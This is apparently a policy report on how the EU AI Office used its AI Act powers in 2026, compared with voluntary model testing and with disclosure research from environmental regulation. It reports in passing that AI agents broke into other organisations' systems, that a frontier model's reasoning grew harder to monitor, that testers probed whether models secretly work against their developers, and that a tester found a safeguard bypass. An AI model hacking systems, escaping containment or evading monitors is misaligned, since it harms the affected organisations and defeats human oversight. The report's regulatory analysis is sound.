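The AI Office's powers clearly cover models that a developer already sells in the EU. Between August and early December 2026, the Office used these powers to ask developers questions, and there is no public sign that it demanded access to a model.

Until August the Office relied on cooperation. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, calls its supervision in that period "very cooperative". Enforcement began in August, within days of the news that AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their incidents by 31 July, according to The Financial Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

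### The August requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out. Virkkunen posted about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

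TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that, according to Virkkunen, one set of requests, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and the other, on copyright and training data, went to about 20. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright set alone, but that was probably the total, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* uses the figure for both sets together.

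In its safety questions, the Office asked about security, specifically whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. It also asked how developers use outside experts to test models and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin reported that Virkkunen described these questions to the Scientific Panel on 9 October and in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. Along with the requests, the Commission sent the companies guidance on carrying out an external evaluation.

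A developer that ignored its letter would have risked a fine, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. But Article 91, which covers models, does not provide for optional requests.

Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that the recipients of the formal requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa. Some developers of advanced models received no request. She explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A cooperative developer may therefore be able to avoid a formal request.

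OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The Next Web, which published her article, had not independently verified the report. If the report is right, this is the clearest known case of the Office using its powers because voluntary disclosure was inadequate.

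### The November questions

By 9 November all the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen said in Lisbon. Three days earlier the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

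A spokesperson said the Commission had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI itself had reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, as Martino Lena points out, and it released the model anyway.

Virkkunen said the Commission asked the new questions because it lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. A request for information cannot solve that problem, because a company cannot report an incident it never noticed. An outside tester who can search the company's internal logs might find such an incident.

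The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against either company, although several news outlets called these steps an investigation. ECO reported that Virkkunen, when asked what might come next, said that requests for information always come first and that starting investigations was "also possible". That suggests she did not regard the questions as a formal investigation.

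### No public demand for a model

As of early December, no public source showed that the Commission had started an evaluation under Article 92 or demanded access to a model. The Office could have started an evaluation without announcing it.

The Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. According to Uuk, the Commission's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting lists industrial AI and driverless vehicles, among other subjects, but no evaluation of a model. This is weak evidence that the Office has not begun one, since it could consult the Board confidentially or at another time.

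In a more telling open letter, which Uuk included in his newsletter of 24 November, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urged EU leaders to follow the EU's requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. People who follow the Office closely evidently believed it had not yet gone beyond requests.

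The delay arose because the law lets the Office test a model for compliance only after finding that the information it requested is insufficient, and in November the Office was still reading the replies. But it could have acted sooner on the ground of systemic risk.

Enforcement may also provoke political retaliation. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under another law. No public evidence shows that the threat has influenced the AI Office.

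### Who could carry out an evaluation

The Office already had over 40 people in its safety unit and was adding 38 more staff to monitor AI companies as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

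These numbers are small for the task. If 40 people in the safety unit were divided equally among the roughly ten companies that received safety questions, each company would get four. Those four would have to read the company's documents, follow up on its incidents and test its models. Virkkunen told reporters that models had become so advanced that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time, according to TVN24.

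The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model, but it does not appear to have announced any appointments. Some of these experts could come from the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members include specialists in model evaluation, hacking risks and measuring computing power. The Commission says that most of the panel's members work in academia. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country.

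The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, self-improving AI systems and the monitoring of models. Punto Informatico reported that the Office sent its requests on the panel's advice, but the first requests went out more than six weeks before that meeting. The panel does not appear to have issued a public alert about any model.

Experts who have recently tested frontier models often did so by working with the developers. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, is a founder of Apollo Research, one of the organisations that OpenAI chose in November to assess its models. The Commission could still appoint experts like him to run an evaluation, but it would have to weigh such ties first.

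### Workshops on outside evaluators

The Office has focused much of its public work on the quality of tests run by others. Developers of models with systemic risk generally have to use outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves. If those evaluators are skilled and independent, the Office can rely more on their reports and has less need to run its own tests.

At an online workshop on 15 July, the Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An evaluator would need to know the subject, such as biology or hacking, and how to test a model for it, and would have to be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the developer. The Office had selected 20 organisations with experience of testing models, and experts from 19 took part. They were generally positive but wanted some points clarified, including how to score financial and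 management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

A second online workshop, planned for January 2027, is about embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) defines this as giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The experts will discuss:

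- whether evaluators should see models that the developer uses only internally, along with training data, usage logs and incident records
- whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term
- what evaluators may publish, and how long a developer may delay publication
- whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators
- whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period

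Embedded evaluators could catch a problem during development, when it is unclear whether the Office can demand access to the model. They might also notice incidents that a company had missed. But the workshop will only gather expert opinion, and the call does not oblige any developer to admit evaluators.

OpenAI has already agreed to something similar with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It announced the agreements in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, the organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of a model. Apollo will receive some unreleased models to find out whether they might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's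 largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and California sued the company over safety the same week ITPro reported the agreements. Outside pressure can therefore be a large part of why a company grants voluntary access. None of the four organisations is an EU body, but the AI Office might see their findings if OpenAI includes them in a Model Report.

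### Hungary's proposal

Hungary wants to put EU experts, rather than private evaluators, inside the companies. In October it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team. The team's experts could join the development and testing of a model, assess its risks, and slow or stop it if they considered it dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that they would need vetting and security clearance. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* adds that laboratories would have to admit evaluators.

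The proposal would combine the close access of the best voluntary testing with the power to halt a model's development as a sanction. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model but does not explicitly let it halt development, so the proposal would probably need a new law.

Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued for the plan before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. He said companies' voluntary commitments were not enough on their own and governments had to take them up. Several other ministers called for international cooperation on AI safety, while some officials put more weight on cybersecurity and investment, according to Newsbomb. Finland and Estonia have made a more modest request. In a letter Politico saw before a meeting of EU leaders on AI, they said Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, Calea Europeană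 reported.

### Compelled and voluntary access compared

The table compares the best-documented voluntary tests, run by UK AISI and CAISI, with what the AI Office could demand. The compelled column describes rules that the Office has not publicly used to obtain a model.

| Question | Voluntary access | Compelled access |
|---|---|---|
| When | Often before release | After release; earlier access is legally disputed |
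| Who receives it | UK AISI or CAISI, sometimes with experts from other agencies | AI Office staff or experts the Commission appoints |
| Which version | Whichever the developer agrees to provide, often with reduced safeguards | The version the Commission specifies, if it suits the aims of the evaluation |
| How deep | In the best cases, reasoning traces, safeguard prototypes and lists of known weaknesses | Up to and beyond what employees can see, including source code and weights |
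| On what terms | By agreement, mainly to inform government and improve the product | By formal decision; the findings can become evidence |
| Speed | Can start as soon as both sides agree | Needs legal grounds, consultation of the AI Board, a formal decision and a deadline |
| Reliability | The developer can refuse or withdraw | The developer cannot lawfully refuse a valid demand, but may contest it or accept a fine |
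| Consequences | Advice that the developer may ignore | Possible changes to the model, restrictions on sale and fines |

Voluntary testing is deep partly because developers help with it. UK AISI met OpenAI about once a week in 2025 and could ask its engineers how a safeguard worked. The Commission's formal powers appear to allow deeper access, since it can require technical access and question a developer, but it would be hard to force engineers to point out a weakness that nobody had asked about.

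Voluntary and compulsory testing both require skilled staff, though a willing developer can make up for some gaps in a tester's knowledge. An unwilling developer can do no more than the Commission's decision requires, so the Office would need to know in advance which model version, tools and internal systems to ask for.

### Are the powers a working substitute?

Every company answered the August requests, which is the best evidence that the powers already work. Those companies included Chinese developers, while CAISI's five known testing agreements are all with American-owned companies. The Office can also demand more than a company chooses to send. If Euronews is right, the Office has already done this with OpenAI and Anthropic, after rejecting their voluntary documents as inadequate.

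UK AISI could not demand access when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it before release. Martino Lena notes that a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Even a developer that publicly favours outside scrutiny may refuse it to a particular institute. The AI Office could at least demand access to a model like Mythos 5.1 once Anthropic had placed it on the EU market.

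The threat of using the powers may also have helped ENISA to obtain Mythos 5, although the Commission credited constructive talks.

The open letter that Uuk describes argues that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on developers' own declarations, and it calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. So far the Office appears to have collected further declarations. Those may be enough to show that a company has no monitoring procedure, but testing is needed to show whether a procedure works.

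The Office's process has also been slow. At least 72 days passed between its first requests and its further questions of 6 November. In roughly the same time in 2025, UK AISI attacked successive versions of the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI strengthened them before and around the launch. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because UK AISI was working with a willing company on a narrow problem, while the Office was questioning about ten companies on several subjects. But developers do not wait for either body, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra while the Office was still collecting answers.

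Judging by this record, the AI Office's powers can now replace voluntary disclosure of documents, but not voluntary testing before release. They could replace voluntary testing after release if the Office used Article 92 and had enough staff.

Even then, access would not settle every question. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request during tests of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but points out that it is a judgement about which error to prefer rather than a technical finding. If the AI Office tested Astra itself, it would have to make the same kind of judgement, and defend it if it wanted to use the result against OpenAI.

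## What theory and other industries say about disclosure to regulators

Like AI developers, companies in other industries must decide how much to show a regulator that can fine them. Economists have worked out when a company gains by coming forward, and data from American environmental regulation show what companies do in practice. The theory and the data both suggest that the threat of punishment can encourage disclosure as well as discourage it.

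### When an offer of access pays

A developer that simply weighs gains against losses will offer access when

B − C − Δp·F > 0

B is the developer's benefit from giving access, and C is its cost, including staff time and the risk that secrets leak. Δp is the added chance of a sanction and F is the size of that sanction, so Δp·F is the added penalty the developer can expect, in money.

Suppose Halden is deciding whether to lend the AI Office an unreleased model. It expects €4 million in benefits, mostly from learning about faults early, and €2 million in costs. It also thinks access would raise the chance of a €60 million fine by 5 percentage points. That fine is only a tenth of the legal maximum for a company of Halden's size, but the added risk still has an expected cost of €3 million. Halden therefore expects to lose €1 million overall, so it doesn't offer the model. It would expect to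 gain €2 million by lending the same model to an institute whose findings never reached a regulator.

The exposure is smaller if the Office would have found out anyway. If Halden thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the Office would learn the same things through a formal request, a whistleblower or a later evaluation, the exposure falls to 40 percent of €3 million, or €1.2 million, and offering access gains Halden €0.8 million. With these numbers, an offer is worthwhile if that chance is above one third.

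A refusal may also lead the Office to look harder at Halden's other products. If that raised the chance of the same fine by 3 percentage points, refusing would have an expected cost to Halden of €1.8 million.

| Who asks for the model | Benefit minus cost | Exposure from access | Cost of refusing | Net gain from offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An institute whose findings never reach a regulator | €2m | €0 | €0 | €2m |
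| A regulator that would otherwise learn nothing | €2m | €3m | €0 | −€1m |
| A regulator with a 60 percent chance of learning the same anyway | €2m | €1.2m | €0 | €0.8m |
| The same regulator, if refusal invites scrutiny | €2m | €1.2m | €1.8m | €2.6m |

In the last row, Halden gains more from an offer to the regulator than from one to the institute. Developers therefore have less reason to withhold if they expect the regulator to use its powers of compulsion. They have most reason to avoid a regulator that can impose large fines but is unlikely to discover anything on its own.

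For unreleased models, the AI Office may be close to that position. It can fine a developer later, but it is unclear whether it can demand a model before release. If Halden expects to repair a fault before launch, it may also think the Office is unlikely to learn of the fault, and the 60 percent in the example would then be too high.

### Lower penalties for those who come forward

The standard economic theory of confession to a regulator comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In the paper's basic case, an authority examines people at random and punishes those it finds have done harm. Anyone who reports the harm first pays a smaller, certain penalty and avoids examination. A person who has done harm will report it if the smaller penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

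If the full fine is €60 million and the chance of detection is 40 percent, a company that stays silent can expect to pay €24 million on average. It would confess if the reduced fine were €24 million or less, a discount of at least 60 percent. If the chance of detection were only 10 percent, the discount would have to be at least 90 percent. The discount must be at least as large as the company's chance of escaping detection, so a regulator that rarely catches anyone has to offer large discounts to companies that confess.

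Kaplow and Shavell show that offering a reduced fine to companies that report their own violations need not weaken deterrence. If the reduced fine equals the average fine a company would expect if it stayed silent, given the chance of being caught, breaking the rules costs as much as before. The authority saves the expense of investigating companies that confess, and companies that dislike risk benefit from knowing what they will pay. The authority's savings can disappear if handling the reports is expensive.

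In an extension of the theory to acts of differing harm, the authority most often examines people who report no harm. It does not examine those who admit the most harmful acts, because they already pay the highest penalty. This supports the idea that reporting nothing can attract scrutiny, although the theory describes the best possible policy rather than what regulators usually do.

In practice, many offenders stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount may be too small, that people may underestimate the risk or not realise they have broken a rule, and that some know they are unlikely to be caught. They add that real discounts are often modest even when punishment is far from certain.

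The AI Act offers no such discount for giving the AI Office access to a model, so a developer that already knows its model breaks the rules has little reason to offer access unless it expects the Office to discover the breach soon.

A developer may also not know what a test will reveal. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) draws on their earlier theoretical work to explain why fear of punishment may stop a company from investigating itself at all. The company has to investigate to find and fix its faults, but doing so leaves records and witnesses that can help a regulator. One of their remedies is to lower the fine to the extent that the regulator relied on the company's own investigation.

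### The American Audit Policy

Companies in the United States had some reason to fear investigating themselves. In several well-publicised cases, companies found that practices they had thought harmless were breaking emission limits, told regulators, and received large fines. The best-known example was the Colorado brewer Coors. Many states responded with laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court, and most of those states also gave some immunity to companies that reported their own violations.

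The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered such laws far too generous. In 1995 it introduced its own Audit Policy, which reduces penalties without promising secrecy. The stated aim of the revised version, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), is to encourage companies to discover, disclose and correct violations of federal environmental law.

The EPA divides a fine into a punitive part and a part that takes back what the company saved by breaking the rules. Under the revised policy, the EPA waives the whole punitive part if the company found the violation through systematic checks, disclosed it within 21 days and generally corrected it within 60. The company must also cooperate and prevent a recurrence. If it meets every condition except the systematic checks, the EPA reduces the punitive part by 75 percent. In both cases, the company still has to repay its savings. A violation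 that caused serious harm does not qualify for either reduction.

*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Researchers have used these disclosures to study why companies come forward and what they choose to reveal.

### Whether enforcement encourages disclosure

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) uses a comprehensive data set on the policy to examine how enforcement affects companies' decisions to report themselves. According to the same researchers' summary of the results in their 2007 paper, a facility was more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected it, taken enforcement action against it or singled it out for closer scrutiny. If fear of punishment mainly made companies hide, these facilities should have disclosed less. Short and Toffel conclude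 that regulators must spend heavily on enforcement to get companies to take part.

Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found a similar pattern among facilities that handle hazardous waste. Frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose than those that faced little risk of inspection. Facilities that reported themselves were also less likely to be inspected later, a reward that the policy did not promise.

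Toffel and Short found the same reward under the Clean Air Act, but the largest reduction went to facilities with good records, whereas in Stafford's data those with poor records gained more. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the later version of their paper, also reports that companies that disclosed went on to comply better, so regulators appear to have been right to trust them.

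Other evidence is less favourable to enforcement. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compares all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. It finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. One possible reason is that the comparison companies had all already faced enforcement, which could hide a difference between disclosers and companies in general. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a 2005 study by Stretesky and Gabriel, which Toffel and Short cite, also used companies that regulators had caught, and it found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections.

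Research on company accounts also casts doubt on the value of sanctions. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years and found 170 that voluntarily corrected earnings figures after past wrongdoing. Companies were more likely to come forward in response to informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to in response to formal sanctions. But a correction also alerts investors, so fear of the regulator is only part of the decision.

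On balance, the environmental studies offer some evidence that a credible threat of discovery increases disclosure, but much less evidence that large fines are enough without inspections.

### What companies choose to disclose

A regulator can receive many disclosures and still learn little about the most serious problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations from 137 cases under the EPA's Audit Policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement.

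| Measure | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Share that concerned anything else, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 |

The $17,800 figure is for cases that the EPA handled itself, and the average in court cases was far higher. The Audit Policy figure is the fine before any discount, so the difference suggests that the disclosed violations were less serious, not just that the EPA was lenient. Many fines in the ordinary cases were missing from the records, but the difference remained when the researchers counted the missing ones as zero.

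One disclosure by the telephone company GTE shows how the totals could mislead. The EPA publicised 600 violations at 314 of the company's sites. Of these, 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, and the rest were missing plans for diesel spills.

Pfaff and Sanchirico consider several explanations. Companies may have confessed to small faults to distract the EPA from large ones, or paperwork errors may have been cheaper to detect than illegal emissions. Admitting to illegal emissions could expose a company to private lawsuits, unlike admitting to a paperwork error it had corrected. The policy also excluded violations that cause serious harm, which must explain some of the pattern.

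Another explanation is the way the discount works. If the EPA waives only the punitive part of a fine, a company gains by disclosing when the punitive share of the fine is larger than its chance of escaping detection. In GTE's case the punitive part was $2.38 million and the company's savings were $52,264, so disclosure removed 98 percent of the fine. GTE would have gained by disclosing even if it had thought the chance of discovery was only 3 percent. For a factory that had saved a lot of money by not installing pollution equipment, the punitive share might be only half, and it would gain only if it thought the EPA had a better than even chance of catching it.

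The researchers did not have the data to test these explanations systematically. The emphasis on reporting rules seems to have lasted. According to an undated article in the National Law Review, nearly 28,000 facilities have disclosed violations since 1995, and about 55 percent of the violations fell under the law on reporting hazardous chemicals, compared with 72 percent in Pfaff and Sanchirico's sample.

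### Reporting to a body that does not enforce

All the Audit Policy disclosures went to an agency that could punish, so these studies cannot show whether companies would have disclosed more to a body without enforcement powers. American aviation has used such a body since 1975, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a programme that lets pilots and others report safety incidents in confidence to the space agency NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. The programme has lasted for decades, but Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by Congress's audit office that neither agency had a formal national system for evaluating the programme's effectiveness. It is evidence that a government can separate collecting safety information from enforcement, but it does not measure how much more people disclose as a result.

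### How AI developers differ

The EPA oversees a huge number of sites, and many of their operators can reasonably hope no inspector will come. By contrast, only about ten companies received the AI Office's safety questions in August 2026, and the Office knows who the main developers are. So a large developer can't expect the Office to overlook it, though it may still expect the Office to lack the staff or skill to find a particular fault. With so few companies, one firm's change of policy can also be mistaken for a trend.

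Those companies will deal with the Office again over each new model. Stafford argues that repeated dealings let a regulator reward disclosure with lighter scrutiny later, and the Office already seems to have spared some cooperative developers a formal request. But a developer may worry that if it gives the Office early access to one model, the Office will expect access to the next and see a refusal as a sign that something is wrong.

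Most importantly, a developer that lends a model for tests is not confessing to a violation. A company that uses the Audit Policy knows what it is admitting and can choose to admit only paperwork errors, whereas a developer lets the testers decide what to look for, and neither side knows what they will find. That could make developers more reluctant than the companies in the environmental studies. But a worrying test result is not in itself a breach of the AI Act.

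A developer can still choose which body receives the model, which version to lend and whether to wait until after release. If the environmental pattern carries over to AI, a developer that fears enforcement might still share documents and older models freely with the regulator while withholding the access most likely to reveal a serious fault.

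## Whether fear of enforcement explains the difference

Evidence from other industries makes it plausible that a developer would withhold its most revealing models from a regulator. The people who know whether AI developers have done this, and why, have said very little in public.

### What people say about motives

No developer, lawyer acting for a developer, or Commission official appears to have said on the record that a developer kept a model from the AI Office because of the risk of enforcement.

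*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article about American control of frontier models from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the plainest claim of this kind. It says the AI Office may request access but "labs are reluctant because it is a regulator". The article names no developer and gives no source. RUSI does research on outside testing, so the writer may have heard this from companies, or may have inferred it.

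The lawyers who have commented publicly tend to discuss the risk of blocking an evaluation. Elisabetta Righini warned in The Next Web about fines for doing so, and she did not say that clients feared what an evaluation would find.

Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gave Schaefer other reasons in May. He said Anthropic might want to use only the best outside testers and to limit the risk of leaks and "bureaucratic drag". He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said UK AISI had "a proven track record". Law was also speaking as an outsider. "Bureaucratic drag" could cover some of the burden of dealing with a regulator, but he didn't mention fines.

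Developers have explained their offers of access more readily than their refusals. According to LaCasse, George Osborne said OpenAI wanted to make sure European institutions and infrastructure were "properly defended". Anthropic has given no detailed account of why it left EU bodies out in April.

We can infer little from this silence. A developer that feared a test would expose a breach would be foolish to say so, because that would invite an investigation. The Commission also has no obvious reason to advertise that its powers deter companies.

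The best systematic evidence that European enforcement changes developers' behaviour concerns product releases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, covers 68 cases in which developers delayed or withheld a release. It tentatively identifies regulation as the main cause of 56 of them, or 82 percent. Data protection law was the biggest obstacle. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the obstacles appeared greater in the EU, probably because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied.

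That comparison involves similar rules and different enforcement, so it is close to the one we would want for early access. But a company that delays a product in the EU avoids the legal risk of selling it there, and a company that refuses to lend the AI Office a test copy but still sells the model in Europe avoids much less of that risk.

### What each explanation predicts

If fear of enforcement is the main reason for the difference, we would expect developers to give more access to bodies that cannot punish them, regardless of country. They should be most reluctant to share unreleased models without safeguards, because tests of those models reveal the most. They should also have little reason to refuse UK AISI.

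The four main rivals lead to different expectations:

- If the US government controls access, American bodies should come first and foreign bodies later, whether or not the foreign bodies can impose fines. Access should open and close when policy in Washington changes.
- If developers worry about secure handling, they should hesitate most over their most dangerous models, and talks should be about security arrangements.
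- If the EU lacks testing capacity, access should grow as the EU hires testers and builds facilities. Well-staffed institutes elsewhere should do better than poorly staffed ones.
- If established relationships matter most, bodies that have tested a company's earlier models should keep getting the new ones, and newcomers should wait.

These explanations overlap. UK AISI may have built good relationships easily because it could not fine anyone. If so, any trust that developers express in the institute partly reflects its lack of enforcement powers. The comparisons are therefore stronger evidence that fear of enforcement cannot be the whole explanation than that it played no part.

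### From 2024 to early 2026

The gap between UK AISI and the AI Office opened well before Washington began restricting access. The Office had tested no models by March 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister, Narayan (2025), said UK AISI had tested over 30 by October 2025. A member of Parliament later cited the early access to Gemini 3 that Google DeepMind had given the institute. In another written answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing.

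American control explains little of the difference in access. The American institute tested models jointly with UK AISI in 2024, and there is no public sign that the American government objected at the time to developers sharing models with Europeans. National loyalty may help explain why American companies were willing to work with their own government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Jackson in 2024 that the American institute had a critical role in "defining U.S. leadership" in AI. But loyalty does not explain why a British body received models and an EU body did not.

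Mistral AI ought to be a useful check, since it is French and the US government has no say over its models. There is no public evidence that it gave the AI Office a model before release. But its models lag well behind the leading American ones, so the Office may have had less reason to ask.

The AI Office's newness explains part of the gap. UK AISI first tested an Anthropic model before release in about June 2024, seven months after the institute's launch. On the same schedule, the AI Office would have received its first pre-release model in September 2024. But in May 2026, more than two years after it began work, the Office was still not known to have received one.

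Limited capacity could account for a longer delay. In April 2026 Politico reported, as LaCasse noted, that officials inside the Office thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority within the EU's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis. Fear of enforcement could also account for a longer delay, because developers had known since 2024 when the Commission's powers would begin. For this period, explanations based on enforcement, capacity and relationships all predict what happened, and no public evidence separates them. The Office may also have asked for very little, as no public record shows it requesting a model before spring 2026.

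### April and May 2026

According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, UK AISI was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Mythos. The institute published its evaluation within a week of the launch. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, from the news site The Next Web.

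If CEPA is right, the AI safety institutes of Japan and Canada did not get access to Mythos either, although neither can fine a developer. Posing no threat of enforcement was evidently not enough to get access. The British institute's record with earlier Anthropic models better explains why it got access when they did not, though it is unclear whether they asked.

In May, OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same law and enforcement date, and both had signed the Code of Practice, but only OpenAI had offered the Commission a model. The law alone therefore cannot explain why they acted differently.

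But the two companies differed in other ways. The American government opposed any wider access to Mythos because of security concerns, according to Schaefer. Anthropic was already in conflict with that government over military uses of its models, and a public quarrel about sharing Mythos abroad could have made the conflict worse. OpenAI also stood to gain commercially. LaCasse described competitors as positioning themselves as alternatives while the EU waited for Anthropic.

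One model may also have been more dangerous than the other, and OpenAI made its offer only after its limited preview had begun. The comparison therefore does not rule out that Anthropic feared enforcement.

### The offer to ENISA

Anthropic's June offer of Mythos to ENISA is the case that best fits the enforcement explanation, because a developer that wanted to satisfy the EU while avoiding its regulator would have made such an offer.

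But Anthropic may have chosen ENISA because the model can hack and ENISA is a cybersecurity agency. Fear of enforcement also doesn't explain the timing, since ENISA had no power to fine Anthropic in April, when the company left it out of the first group of partners.

A case involving a model without special hacking abilities would be a cleaner test. If a developer gave such a model to another EU body but refused it to the AI Office, cybersecurity could not explain the refusal. No such case appears to be public.

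### The American restriction of June 2026

American policy soon complicated the offer to ENISA. RUSI notes that Anthropic announced it was widening access to Mythos on 2 June, the same day the White House issued its executive order on early access for the American government. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards for general use.

UK AISI had tested both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a House of Lords debate on 16 June, quotes a minister as saying that developers respected the institute and "that is why it has early access". The British government has an interest in that explanation, but the explanation fits the institute's track record.

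One peer said in the debate that the institute had found ways around both models' safeguards before launch, including one that could help someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer added that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this account. If the peer was right, the episode shows why a developer might prefer a tester that can only advise it.

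On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. A peer told the Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to act.

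The government was concerned that adversaries might exploit a jailbreak. Anthropic did not think this justified the order, and more than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026), an Associated Press story.

CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick partly relented two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks, and he allowed it to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". Anthropic said these were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says OpenAI stated on the same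 day that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and had given the authorities the partners' details.

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. By then, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered Washington more early access to end the dispute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

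The United States took the harshest known government action against a frontier model in 2026, when a single letter led to two models going offline. Anthropic responded by giving that government more access, which counts against a simple version of the enforcement explanation. It is unclear whether early testing helped bring the jailbreak to the government's attention. Still, fear of sanctions can lead a developer to cooperate when refusing would have even worse consequences, as in the model of the access decision. The AI Office could not put that kind of pressure on Anthropic in June.

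The restriction also gave Anthropic a reason unrelated to the AI Act to keep Mythos 5 from ENISA, because giving the model to foreign nationals in Athens would have violated an American order.

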